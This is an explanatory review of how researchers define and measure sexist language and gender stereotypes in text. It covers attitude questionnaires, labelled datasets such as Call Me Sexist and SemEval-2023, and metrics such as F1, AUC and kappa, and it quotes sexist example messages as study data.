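# Sexist Language and Gender Stereotypes in Text: How They Are Measured and What Each Measure Detects

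## Sexism, stereotypes and toxicity as three different things to measure

Sexist language is speech or writing that belittles people, or confines them to certain roles, because of their sex. Most of it concerns women. Psychologists have written questionnaires about the attitudes behind it since the 1930s, and since the mid-2010s computer scientists have built programs that look for it in tweets, comments and forum posts. Online platforms want such programs because moderators could not read everything users post. Social scientists want them to measure how common sexist remarks are, in which communities, and whether they are increasing.

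Building a sexism detector from scratch takes thousands of messages labelled by people, so many researchers use an existing score instead. They usually choose a toxicity score, which rates how rude or disrespectful a message is and most often comes from Google's Perspective API, an online rating service. Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, proposed a stereotype score that runs from −1 to 1 and rises with how strongly a sentence expresses a stereotype. Liu argued that this score separates sexist from non-sexist messages better than a toxicity score does. Neither score measures sexism directly, because a message can be sexist, contain a stereotype or be rude, and any one of these can be true without the others.

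### Sexism

Sexism has no agreed definition, as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2019) notes. The recommendation's own definition covers any act, image or words based on the idea that someone is inferior because of their sex, if they have one of five harmful purposes or effects, including "maintaining and reinforcing gender stereotypes". *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex".

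Both definitions contain the word stereotype, but they use it differently, so a measure of one can't stand in for a measure of the other. Stereotyping is a form of sexism under the dictionary definition, so the remark that girls are tidier than boys is sexist, whereas under the Council's wording it is sexist only if an idea of inferiority lies behind it. Two careful labellers, each using one of these definitions, would therefore mark some messages differently.

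Psychologists also divide sexism by its tone. Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, distinguished hostile from benevolent sexism and found that the two correlate positively, although one looks like dislike and the other like affection. Hostile sexism is an openly negative attitude towards women, or towards women who depart from traditional roles. An example is the complaint that many women seek special favours and call it equality. Benevolent sexism sounds kind but treats women as weaker, purer or in need of protection, as in the belief that "women should be cherished and protected by men" (*Gender and Sexual Orientation Differences in Sexist Attitudes Among Korean Adults*). Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, cite research in which benevolent sexism affected women's cognitive performance more strongly than hostile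 sexism did, so a measure that detects only hostile messages misses a harmful form of sexism.

Attitude questionnaires measure opinions, but Samory and colleagues point out that a message can also be sexist through its wording alone. They call a message sexist in content if it expresses a sexist opinion ("Women are inferior to men") and sexist in phrasing if it attacks or demeans someone because of their sex ("Basic bitch"). A message that meets either criterion counts as sexist.

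### Gender stereotypes

A gender stereotype is a generalised belief about what women or men are like, or ought to be like. Descriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how women and men typically behave, such as "Men are better leaders than women". Prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how they should behave, such as "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games". Usage varies, which can mislead readers, and Samory and colleagues classify the football statement under "behavioral expectations" and use "stereotype" only for descriptive claims and comparisons.

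Researchers can measure descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes separately by asking how typical a trait is of a group and how desirable it is in that group. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, used this method and describes an earlier study by Martin in which adults rated 25 traits for boys and girls aged four to seven. The typicality ratings for boys and girls differed on 24 of the traits, but the desirability ratings differed on only 16, so the adults saw some traits as more typical of one sex without rating them as more desirable for that sex.

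Koenig writes that people who break a descriptive stereotype cause surprise, while those who break a prescriptive one provoke anger and can be penalized, for instance by not getting a job. In an experiment by Gill that Koenig cites, participants judged men and women with equivalent résumés. Participants' descriptive stereotypes did not predict their evaluations, but their prescriptive stereotypes predicted prejudice against women who pursued masculine roles. This evidence suggests that prescriptive stereotypes are more closely related to sexism, but a single stereotype score combines both kinds.

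Sociologists treat stereotypes as beliefs, prejudice as an emotional attitude and discrimination as behaviour (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025, *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*). The dictionary definition of sexism covers all three, so a measure of stereotypes can capture at most part of it.

### Where they overlap, and where rudeness comes in

Chiril, Benamara and Moriceau (2021), in *Be nice to your wife! The restaurants are closed*, state the point plainly: a message that contains a stereotype need not be sexist, and a sexist message need not contain a stereotype. One of their examples is a French tweet that quotes the sentence "football is not for girls" and adds "it's over now!" The stereotype is there in full, but the writer is celebrating its end. The opposite case is a gendered insult, which demeans a woman as a woman and makes no claim about what women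 are like. (That cell of the table has a blurred edge, since some insults do carry a stereotype, of the hysterical woman for example.)

Each cell below holds a polite message and a rude one. Most are examples from Samory and colleagues and from Chiril and colleagues. The claim about discrimination is a constructed example.

| | Contains a gender stereotype | Contains no gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|
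| **Sexist** | Polite: "women can't drive" <br> Rude: "A slut's place is in the kitchen" | Polite: "Women no longer face any discrimination" <br> Rude: "Basic bitch" |
| **Not sexist** | Polite: "football is not for girls": it's over now! <br> Rude: a complaint that an advertisement shows women as "a screaming hysterical bitch" | Polite: "I love pizza but I hate hotdogs" <br> Rude: "Are you fucking stupid?" |

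Readers are most likely to dispute the polite message at the top right. Samory and colleagues classify the denial that inequality still exists as sexist content because it counts as sexist in several of the questionnaires they draw on, but someone else might call it a factual mistake.

A message in any of the four cells can be polite or rude, so toxicity has to be a third property. The Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition doesn't mention sex. "Are you fucking stupid?" clearly fits it, while "women can't drive" hardly does. Liu uses a wider definition, under which toxic language is offensive, harmful or discriminatory. By that standard every sexist message is toxic, however mild its tone. But Liu's toxicity numbers come from the Perspective API, so they reflect the narrower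 definition.

### From a score to a detector

To turn a score into a detector, someone has to pick a threshold and label every message above it sexist. The table below gives the eight messages invented scores, chosen to be plausible and easy to count with.

| Message | Sexist? | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Stereotype (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slut's place is in the kitchen | yes | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Are you fucking stupid? | no | 0.85 | −0.6 |
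| Basic bitch | yes | 0.80 | −0.7 |
| Complaint about the advertisement | no | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Women can't drive | yes | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| "Football is not for girls": it's over now! | no | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Women no longer face any discrimination | yes | 0.10 | −0.3 |
| I love pizza but I hate hotdogs | no | 0.05 | −0.9 |

With the toxicity threshold at 0.75, the detector flags three messages, two of them sexist. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are sexist, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of sexist messages that it flags, is 2/4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. The same formula gives 0.67 for the non-sexist class, where the detector leaves five messages unflagged, three of them correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.62.

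If the threshold is lowered to 0.08, the detector flags every message except the one about pizza. Recall rises to 1 and F1 for the sexist class to 0.73. But three of the four harmless messages are now flagged, so F1 for the non-sexist class falls to 0.40, and macro-F1, the average of the two, falls to 0.56. The scores for the sexist class alone would make this look like an improvement, even though the detector now flags nearly every message.

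Macro-F1 gives a low score to a program that never labels a text sexist, even when its accuracy is high. Samory and colleagues' Call Me Sexist dataset of tweets, questionnaire items and edited messages contains 13,631 texts by Liu's count, of which 1,809 are sexist. A program that labelled every text not sexist would be right 87% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.46.

Precision also depends on the share of messages that are sexist. The detector with the 0.75 threshold catches half of the sexist messages and wrongly flags a quarter of the others. Its precision is 67% in the toy set, where half the messages are sexist. With the same error rates, precision would drop to about 23% in a collection with as small a share of sexist messages as the real one. An F1 from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect on ordinary posts.

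AUC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require a threshold or depend on the mix of sexist and non-sexist messages. It is the probability that a random sexist message gets a higher score than a random non-sexist one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The toy set has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The sexist message has the higher toxicity score in 10 of them, so the AUC is 10/16, or about 0.63.

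The stereotype score also gets 10 of the 16 pairs right, but the two scores do well on different messages. The toxicity score ranks "Basic bitch" above three of the four non-sexist messages and "women can't drive" above only two. The stereotype score ranks "women can't drive" above all four and "Basic bitch" above only one, which is worse than chance. The overall AUC does not show this difference. The toxicity score is the better choice for studying insults and the stereotype score for studying condescension, even though their AUCs are equal.

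### Whether the labels and the measure can be trusted

People have to supply the labels in the "Sexist?" column, and they disagree. Kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Suppose two labellers each call 10 of 100 messages sexist, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Labellers guessing at those rates would agree on about 82, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

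Versions of kappa differ in what they count as chance. Randolph's version assumes that guessers use every label equally often. With two labels, that makes chance agreement 50%, and the same pair of labellers scores 0.80. Samory and colleagues use Randolph's version and report 0.62 for sexist content and 0.82 for sexist phrasing. Chiril and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for stereotype labels on 1,000 tweets. Comparing kappas across studies is risky because the versions differ, but the two figures from Samory and colleagues can be compared with each other. People agree more easily on a sexist insult than on a sexist opinion, so the reference labels are least reliable for the messages that toxicity scores are most likely to miss.

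Even with good labels, a measure may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't capture the concept it is meant to capture. Samory and colleagues tested a crude baseline that labels a message sexist if it contains any gender word, such as "woman" or "mother". It reached a macro-F1 of 73% on one older collection of tweets. The sexist and non-sexist tweets in that collection were about different topics, so a few words were enough to tell them apart without detecting sexism.

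Minimal edits expose this kind of failure. A person changes as few words as possible in a sexist message until it is no longer sexist. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" becomes "women are usually not as tall as men". The gender words are unchanged, and the baseline gives both versions the same label.

Liu concludes from scatter plots that stereotype scores are better than toxicity scores at ranking sexist messages above non-sexist ones. The paper reports no AUC or F1 for either score. It also doesn't break the results down by content and phrasing or by hostile and benevolent sexism, so they don't show which kinds of sexism each score detects.

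## Definitions of sexism taken from psychological questionnaires

The distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism comes from a questionnaire that psychologists wrote to measure people's attitudes. Much of the definition behind the labels in the Call Me Sexist dataset also comes from such questionnaires, so anyone who tests a toxicity or stereotype score against those labels relies on how the questionnaires define sexism.

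### How an attitude scale works

An attitude scale is a list of statements, called items, and respondents mark how far they agree with each one. A single answer is weak evidence of a person's attitude, because people can misread a statement or agree with it for odd reasons. The average over many items is much more reliable.

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which Glick and Fiske published in 1996, has 11 items on hostile sexism and 11 on benevolent sexism. Respondents rate each item from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A typical hostile item is "Women are too easily offended". The benevolent items fall into three groups, about protecting women ("A good woman should be set on a pedestal by her man"), women having a finer character than men ("Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess"), and romance ("Every man ought to have a woman he adores").

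Six of the 22 items are reverse-coded, so agreeing with them lowers the score. These items help researchers catch respondents who agree with everything. EMERGE's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)*, a reference page for survey researchers, gives the scoring rules. If someone answers 4 to "Women are too easily offended" and 1 to the reverse-coded "Feminists are making entirely reasonable demands of men", the second answer is scored as 5 − 1 = 4, and the two average 4. Researchers average either all 22 answers or each half separately.

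The Modern Sexism Scale, which Swim and co-authors published in 1995, measures a different attitude, held by people who reject old-fashioned discrimination but think women have little left to complain about. Samory and colleagues list its three themes: denial that discrimination continues, antagonism towards women's demands, and resentment of special favours for women. One item, "It is easy to understand the anger of women's groups in America", is reverse-coded, so respondents who disagree with it score higher. People can express such opinions without insulting anyone or making any claim about what women are like, so the text may contain little that toxicity scores or stereotype scores can detect.

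### The evidence for two kinds of sexism

Glick and Fiske tested their inventory in six studies with 2,250 respondents. Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy*, then gave it to more than 15,000 people in 19 countries. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance a model of how many underlying attitudes produce the answers, then check how well it fits the data. Their fit index runs from 0 to 1. In the United States, a model with one general sexist attitude scored 0.76, and a model with separate hostile and benevolent attitudes scored 0.90. Dividing benevolent sexism into its three groups raised the score to 0.95. This model fitted significantly better than every alternative in 16 of the 19 countries.

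People who scored higher on hostile sexism also tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, but the average correlation was only 0.37 among women and 0.23 among men, so many people held one attitude much more strongly than the other.

Glick and colleagues also tested how the two kinds of sexism relate to stereotypes of women. In 12 of the countries, respondents listed up to ten traits that they associated with women and rated each from −3 (extremely negative) to 3 (extremely positive). After the researchers controlled for the overlap between the two sexism scores, people with higher hostile scores listed more negative traits, such as "sly", and people with higher benevolent scores listed more positive ones, such as "tender". Of the 24 correlations, 22 were statistically significant.

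The evidence has some weaknesses. Most respondents were students, and only the Dutch sample came close to representing its country. The reverse-coded items translated badly, so Glick and colleagues left all six out of their analyses. The evidence is also weaker for the finer divisions than for the main one. In *Beliefs about Sexual Assault in India and Britain*, the three groups of benevolent items appeared only among the British respondents. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related items, was 0.69 for the protection items in Britain and 0.38 in India. *Attitudes towards Trans Men and Women in Spain* reports some evidence against the main division too, because a single sexism attitude fitted the Spanish answers adequately, although two fitted slightly better.

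### From questionnaire items to a codebook

Samory and colleagues needed a definition of sexism that labellers could apply to tweets. No single scale covered the whole subject, so they started with seven, including the two described above, and added 22 on related topics such as feminism and male roles. They required scales to be public and in English, and items to be full sentences that a person could agree or disagree with.

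The pool held 941 items, of which 105 were removed because they were too narrow. Some named a country, including the one about women's groups in America. Others presupposed Western religious customs, applied to only one sex or had a strongly sexual theme. Another 72 were removed as duplicates or near duplicates, which were present because scale authors often reuse older items. Of the 764 that remained, 536 were sexist statements and 228 were reverse-coded, which made them examples of non-sexist statements.

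Five crowdworkers then labelled each item as sexist or not. They were people in the United States doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they first had to pass a test on the definition. The majority label matched the scale's own label for 743 items, or 97.25%, whereas calling every item sexist would have matched 70%. The 21 mismatches were mostly items expressing benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Questionnaire items are written to express one clear opinion, while tweets are often ambiguous, so labellers probably overlook more benevolent sexism in tweets.

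To build the codebook, the written instructions for labellers, one author sorted the items of the seven original scales into four categories of sexist content. The last column of the table shows how often crowdworkers chose the same category.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Match with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | How women, and men, ought to behave to fit traditional roles | A woman should not let her date see that she is cleverer than he is | about 92% |
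| Stereotypes and comparisons | How women and men supposedly differ | "Men are better leaders than women" | about 100% |
| Endorsement of inequality | Inequality exists and is justified | In many jobs "men should be given preference over women in being hired or promoted" | about 43% |
| Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism | Inequality is over, or feminism is wrong | A tweet that calls feminism a "poison of victimhood" | about 53% |

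These percentages come from a test on 91 sexist items. Crowdworkers could choose one of the four categories, "not sexist" or "can't tell". At least three of the five agreed on a label for 78 items, and 63 of those labels matched the researchers'. The two low figures rest on very few items, 3 matches out of 7 and 8 out of 15. But the crowdworkers' errors followed a pattern. They often labelled endorsements of inequality as behavioural expectations, and denials of inequality as stereotypes and comparisons. Using such labels to measure what share of sexism consists of stereotypes may therefore give a figure that is somewhat too high.

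The four categories sort opinions by the kind of claim they make, regardless of tone. Under the codebook's definitions, "Women should be cherished and protected by men" and the rule about not appearing smarter than a date are both behavioural expectations. The content labels alone can't show whether a score works better on hostile or benevolent sexism.

The questionnaire items cover only opinions, so the codebook adds three categories for phrasing, which labellers judge separately: uncivil and sexist (such as "Burn all women!"), uncivil but not sexist, and civil. The second category keeps ordinary swearing from being counted as sexism, a mistake Samory and colleagues found when they relabelled older collections.

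### Where questionnaires fit messages badly

Psychologists showed that a person's average over many answers measures an attitude. Samory and colleagues treat each item as a sexist or non-sexist sentence, but factor analysis can't establish whether a single sentence is sexist. For example, "Men are complete without women" is a reverse-coded item of the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, so agreement counts against sexism. Posted in a forum for men who have sworn off women, the same sentence would read as contempt. A respondent who marks "agree" on a questionnaire also clearly endorses the statement, whereas someone who posts it on Twitter may be quoting it to mock it.

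Survey design also affects which statements a questionnaire includes. Glick and colleagues report that Americans strongly rejected draft items that bluntly asserted women's inferiority, so the inventory doesn't include them. This makes sense for a survey, because an item that nearly everyone rejects is no use for distinguishing between respondents. But people do post such claims, and a detector has to catch them.

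Pooling older scales brings back some blunt statements, but it also makes the pool dated. Of the 29 scales that Samory and colleagues list, 17 appeared before 1990, the oldest in 1936, and only one after 1999. An item in the Attitudes towards Women Scale, from the early 1970s, is about the freedom of "the modern girl". The pool also has a gap on sexual matters because items with a sexual theme were removed. None of the four content categories is about treating women as sexual objects. By contrast, the EXIST competitions of 2021 and 2022, in which research teams built sexism detectors for the same data, had separate categories for objectification and sexual violence.

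### Social-science theory in detection research

Even with these faults, a definition built from scales is more systematic than most. In *Divided by discipline?*, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) reviewed research from 2012 to 2022 on measuring online sexism and misogyny and analysed 45 papers in detail. Of these, 32 sorted texts into two classes, sexist (or misogynistic) and not. Definitions varied between papers. Some researchers used misogyny as a synonym for sexism, and others reserved it for the most extreme form. The labels came from an existing dataset in 24 papers, and social scientists did the labelling in only two.

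The review describes only a few papers that based their labels on a psychological theory of sexism. Jha and Mamidi (2017) used Glick and Fiske's theory to separate benevolent from hostile tweets. Singh and co-authors (2021) used only the hostile half of the theory to label dialogue from television sitcoms. Zeinert and co-authors (2021), who labelled Danish posts, added a category for neosexism, a conflict between egalitarian values and lingering negative feelings towards women. Neosexism was the most common form of misogyny in their data and caused most of the difficulties from disagreement between labellers.

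Samory and colleagues' crowdworkers had similar trouble with denials of inequality, though they worked in another language and with another codebook, so the difficulty probably comes from the opinions themselves, which sound like ordinary political argument. Dutta and colleagues cite another possible reason from research by Swim and co-authors (2004), which found that people who hold modern sexist beliefs are less likely to notice everyday sexist behaviour. If some labellers hold those beliefs, they will tend to mark denials of inequality as harmless, and a detector trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

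### Sexism questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have also begun giving these questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, hoping that a short test will predict how a model behaves. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (October 2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested this assumption by giving the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory to 17 models, one item at a time, and repeating the procedure five times.

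Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on a racism scale (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But their answers depended on trivial features of the prompt. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 86% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B only 19%.

To test behaviour, Jung and colleagues had 16 of the models write reference letters for 24 female and 24 male candidates who differed in age and occupation. They counted words that earlier research had linked to stereotypes of women, such as "warm" and "caring", and of men, such as "brilliant" and "ambitious". From these counts they computed a score that is above 1 when the letters follow the stereotypes. Models with lower sexism scores on the questionnaire tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the questionnaire but had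 the highest letter score, 1.75. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a routine request for a letter doesn't. The inventory predicts behaviour better in people, and they cite research that linked ambivalent sexism to harsher evaluations of female job applicants.

The measure of stereotyping in the letters is also flawed, because its list of words typical of women includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Letters about women use "her" where letters about men use "his", so ordinary grammar raises the score. The models' ranking is also uncertain, because their averages range only from 1.42 to 1.75 and a single model's score often varied by 0.05 to 0.1 between runs. The study is therefore good evidence that the questionnaire did not predict how stereotyped these models' letters were, but weaker evidence that models with lower questionnaire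 scores wrote more stereotyped letters. Although all the models date from 2025 or earlier, a researcher who wants a language model to label sexist text has no good reason to choose one for its low score on the questionnaire.

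## Human-labelled collections of sexist text and the share that is stereotype

Researchers test toxicity and stereotype scores against human labels. Those labels depend on how sexism was defined, where the researchers looked for messages, who read them and how many votes a message needed to count as sexist. The same choices affect the share of sexist messages that contain a stereotype, which limits how well a stereotype score can detect sexist messages.

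### Finding the messages

Sexist messages are too rare for random sampling to work. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a report on a competition to build sexism detectors, cites an estimate that abuse of all kinds could make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of posts. Even at 1%, a random sample of 20,000 posts would contain only about 200 abusive ones, and fewer sexist ones. So researchers search for posts likely to be sexist, usually by keyword.

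The keywords affect which kinds of sexism end up in a collection. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of the EXIST competitions tried to limit this effect in their collection of tweets from 2021 and 2022. They started with more than 400 English and Spanish expressions, some common in remarks that belittle women and others less so, and downloaded over eight million tweets. They kept the 346 expressions that returned enough tweets and drew about the same number for each, with no more than one tweet per author, so that no single phrase or user could dominate the resulting 10,034 tweets. But the mix of topics still depends on the list of expressions. If more expressions concern housework than rape, the collection may contain a larger share of stereotypes than Twitter as a whole.

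Kirk and colleagues combined six sampling methods to get 20,000 comments. Half came from Gab, a social network with many far-right users, and half from 24 Reddit forums where men discuss seduction, men's rights or their resentment of women. They used scores from the Perspective API in selecting 7,000 of the 10,000 comments from each site. One method picked 1,000 comments on which the API's toxicity score differed from a purpose-built sexism classifier's score by at least 0.8. Test results for toxicity scores on this collection therefore partly reflect the sampling, and the scores might do better or worse on ordinary posts from the same sites.

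Labellers marked 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments (14%) as abuse aimed mainly at other groups, such as racism or antisemitism. Many of these are likely to get high toxicity scores, so using toxicity to detect sexism will produce more false alarms in this collection than in one where the non-sexist messages are friendly.

### Choosing labellers and counting votes

Kirk and colleagues hired 19 women, who each had to pass a test on 200 comments. Three of them labelled each comment, and experts decided the label whenever the three disagreed on whether it was sexist. The researchers also gave 200 comments with known labels to 176 crowdworkers, had seven of them label each one, and took the majority label.

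The crowd correctly labelled 96% of the 57 sexist comments but only 4% of the other 143, so it called almost everything sexist. The trained women's majority label was right for 96% of all 200. On the sexist comments, the crowd chose the correct one of four categories 28% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the trained women did so 84% of the time. The comparison probably favours the trained women, because they had to pass a similar test to get the job, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

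The labels also depend on how many votes a message needs to be classed as sexist. Suppose 40% of all possible labellers would call a certain tweet sexist. If five of them read it and three votes are enough, the tweet has a 32% chance of being labelled sexist. If 60% would call it sexist, the chance is 68%. If the rule required all five votes, the chances would be 1% and 8%. A majority vote gives stable labels for clear cases, but five other people could easily give a borderline tweet the opposite label.

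### Relabelling the older tweets

Much of the Call Me Sexist dataset consists of tweets that other researchers had already collected and labelled. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, based their labelling criteria on critical race theory. They filtered Twitter for two months using keywords they expected to find in racist or sexist tweets, then labelled the results themselves with help from one outsider. Their collection has about 16,000 tweets, 3,383 of them with sexist content, according to *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022). Jha and Mamidi (2017) wanted examples of benevolent sexism as well, so they searched for phrases and hashtags that people often use to express it. Three outside labellers checked the results.

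Samory and colleagues then had crowdworkers relabel samples of both sets and of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled neither racist nor sexist. They also searched for tweets from 2008 to 2019 containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". Five crowdworkers applied the codebook to each tweet, and a tweet counted as sexist if at least three found it sexist in content or phrasing.

| Set | Origin | Tweets labelled | Sexist | Share |
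|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets | 678 | 278 | 41% |
| "Benevolent" | Jha and Mamidi's additions | 678 | 183 | 27% |
| "Other" | Waseem and Hovy's tweets without racism or sexism | 678 | 8 | 1% |
| "Call me sexist, but" | Search for the phrase | 1,280 | 773 | 60% |

Most of the tweets that earlier researchers had labelled sexist lost the label. Samory and colleagues treat the old labels as mistakes, and some plainly were. One "hostile" tweet hopes that someone named Kat "gets hit by a bus", which is vicious but has nothing to do with her sex. Other tweets probably lost the label because the rules had changed. Under the codebook, a tweet is sexist in content only if it directly states a sexist opinion. The crowdworkers had also tended to overlook benevolent sexism in the questionnaire items, so the count of 183 may be too low.

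The sets' names can also be misleading. The "benevolent" set includes a tweet by a woman who won't join a protest because an "insecure feminist" created it. She is rejecting feminism, not praising women as a group or offering them protection. Samory and colleagues suspect that earlier labellers misread its hashtag, #adaywithoutwomen, as a compliment. We therefore learn little about hostile and benevolent sexism by comparing a score's results on the two sets.

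Samory and colleagues removed the phrase "call me sexist, but" from tweets before anyone labelled them. In a pilot study, labellers who saw the phrase took it as a disclaimer and tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist, a statistically significant effect. With the phrase removed, labellers judged text such as "please tell me why all women suck at driving" on its own, so the message they judged was slightly different from the one the writer had posted.

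Removing the phrase "call me sexist, but" doesn't undo its effect on the sampling, because people who write it are usually about to state an opinion about women. The search for this phrase supplied 773 of the sexist texts in the dataset. Another 536 are questionnaire items, which are written as opinions, and the other three sets supplied only 469. About three quarters of the sexist texts come from sources that favour stated opinions over insults, which gives a stereotype score an advantage over a toxicity score on this dataset.

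Stereotypes and comparisons were the largest category of sexist content in the "hostile", "benevolent" and "call me sexist, but" sets, followed by behavioural expectations. Tweets endorsing or denying inequality were less common, though the "call me sexist, but" set had more of them. Most tweets in every set were civil, so whether they counted as sexist depended only on their content. Among the uncivil tweets in the "hostile" set, about as many were non-sexist as sexist, so incivility was a poor indicator of sexism.

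These rankings leave out some messages, because a tweet can get enough votes to count as sexist without getting enough for any one category. If two labellers choose stereotypes, one chooses behavioural expectations and two choose "not sexist", the tweet is sexist by three votes to two but has no agreed category. For 19% of the messages, no content label won three votes. Samory and colleagues report a majority on overall sexism for 100% of messages, but this is guaranteed when five people choose between two options. Because the crowdworkers also tended to label denials of inequality as stereotypes, the exact share of stereotypes is uncertain, though it was probably still the largest category.

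### Where other schemes put stereotypes

Other researchers have defined the stereotype category differently. In 2018, teams at the IberEval and EvalIta competitions sorted misogynous tweets with a scheme by Anzovino and co-authors. *Semi-supervised Multi-task Learning for Multi-label Fine-grained Sexism Classification* (Abburi, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) lists the scheme's categories as stereotype and objectification, discredit, sexual harassment and threats of violence, dominance, and derailing. A claim that women are bad at maths and a remark that reduces a woman to her body therefore fall into the same category.

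EXIST has a separate category for objectification but combines stereotyping with dominance. The combined category covers messages that suggest women are more or less suited to certain tasks, or somehow inferior to men. Messages about the physical qualities women need to fit traditional roles count as objectification, although they are prescriptive stereotypes. The other three categories are "ideological and inequality" (which covers attacks on feminism), "sexual violence", and "misogyny and non-sexual violence". A tweet can belong to several categories at once. Because the two schemes combine stereotypes with different things, a detector's score on one scheme's stereotype category is weak evidence of how it would do on the other's.

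In *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework*, Parikh, Abburi and colleagues (2019) used a finer set of 23 categories to label 13,023 accounts from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism they have suffered or witnessed. Two of the categories are for stereotypes. Role stereotyping means false generalisations about which roles suit women or men, and attribute stereotyping means false beliefs about their qualities or tastes. In one account, a father tells his daughter that it's nice to see her "finally doing women's work". It is labelled as both role stereotyping and moral policing, which means promoting discriminatory rules of conduct for women in the name of morality. If labellers had to choose one category, they might choose moral policing, and the account would not be counted as a stereotype.

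Parikh and colleagues had two people label most accounts independently. Agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.584 averaged over the categories. The final labels are more consistent than this, because the researchers kept accounts on which the two sets of labels matched exactly and had labellers reconsider some of the mismatches. This selection probably removed some of the accounts that were hardest to label. The researchers also warn that their category frequencies don't reflect how common each kind of sexism is, partly because they favoured short entries.

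### The share of stereotypes in the SemEval-2023 comments

Kirk and colleagues give the most detailed published breakdown. They define sexist content as any abuse of women, implicit or explicit, that is based on their gender, or on gender combined with another trait such as race or religion. This excludes stereotypes about men that don't also target women, but the Call Me Sexist codebook includes them. Kirk and colleagues assign each of their 4,854 sexist comments to one of four categories and one of 11 subcategories.

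| Category | What it covers | Share | Subcategories closest to stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm, and encouragement to harm women | 9% | none |
| Derogation | Open insults, attacks and dehumanising comparisons | 47% | Descriptive attacks (21%) |
| Animosity | Subtle or implicit sexism, casual slurs | 34% | Immutable differences and stereotypes (12%); backhanded compliments (2%) |
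| Prejudiced discussion | Denial or justification of discrimination and mistreatment | 10% | none |

The only subcategory with "stereotypes" in its name contains 12% of the sexist comments, such as the claim that men's and women's brains "are wired different". But two other subcategories also include stereotypes in the ordinary sense. Descriptive attacks include negative generalisations about women's abilities, intellect and character, and backhanded compliments include the belief that women are delicate, which is a benevolent stereotype. The three subcategories together make up 35% of the sexist comments, so the share that is stereotype ranges from 12% to 35%, depending on which subcategories are counted.

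The wider share allows a rough calculation of how well a detector could do using stereotypes alone. A detector that flagged every comment in those three subcategories and nothing else would have perfect precision and 35% recall. Its F1 would be 0.52 for the sexist class and 0.91 for the non-sexist class, giving a macro-F1 of 0.71. A real stereotype score could do better, because some comments in the other subcategories also contain stereotypes. For example, one comment that Kirk and colleagues use to illustrate prejudiced discussion justifies men's dominance in boardrooms on the grounds that companies need to be run efficiently. The calculation also ignores the mistakes a real score would make.

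Threats, aggressive attacks, dehumanising comparisons and casual slurs make up 54% of the sexist comments in this collection, whereas most of the relabelled tweets that Samory and colleagues studied were civil. A toxicity score therefore has more to detect on Gab and in hostile Reddit forums than in tweets that begin "call me sexist, but". A score that outperforms another on one of these collections may not do so on the other.

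### Reporting sexism and expressing it

People often repeat sexist remarks in order to complain about them. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"*, built a French collection to separate such reports from sexist messages. They borrowed from speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying something, and distinguished three kinds of message with sexist content:

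- Direct messages address the target, as in "You're a woman I'll never agree with you about football".
- Descriptive messages talk about a woman or women without addressing them, as in "Women love cleaning the house".
- Reporting messages relate or denounce someone else's sexism, as in "My boss asked me: 'who's going to cook for your husband when you're away?'"

Chiril and colleagues regard only direct and descriptive messages as really sexist, because someone who reports a sexist remark isn't committed to its truth and usually disapproves of it. The distinction also matters in practice, because a platform that deleted reports of sexist remarks would silence the people who had suffered the sexism.

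Five master's students in communication and gender labelled the tweets after training on 300 examples. On 1,000 tweets that all five labelled, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.72 for whether a tweet had sexist content. It was 0.71 when they also had to choose the kind, including whether the tweet reported or expressed sexism, so the extra distinction barely lowered their agreement.

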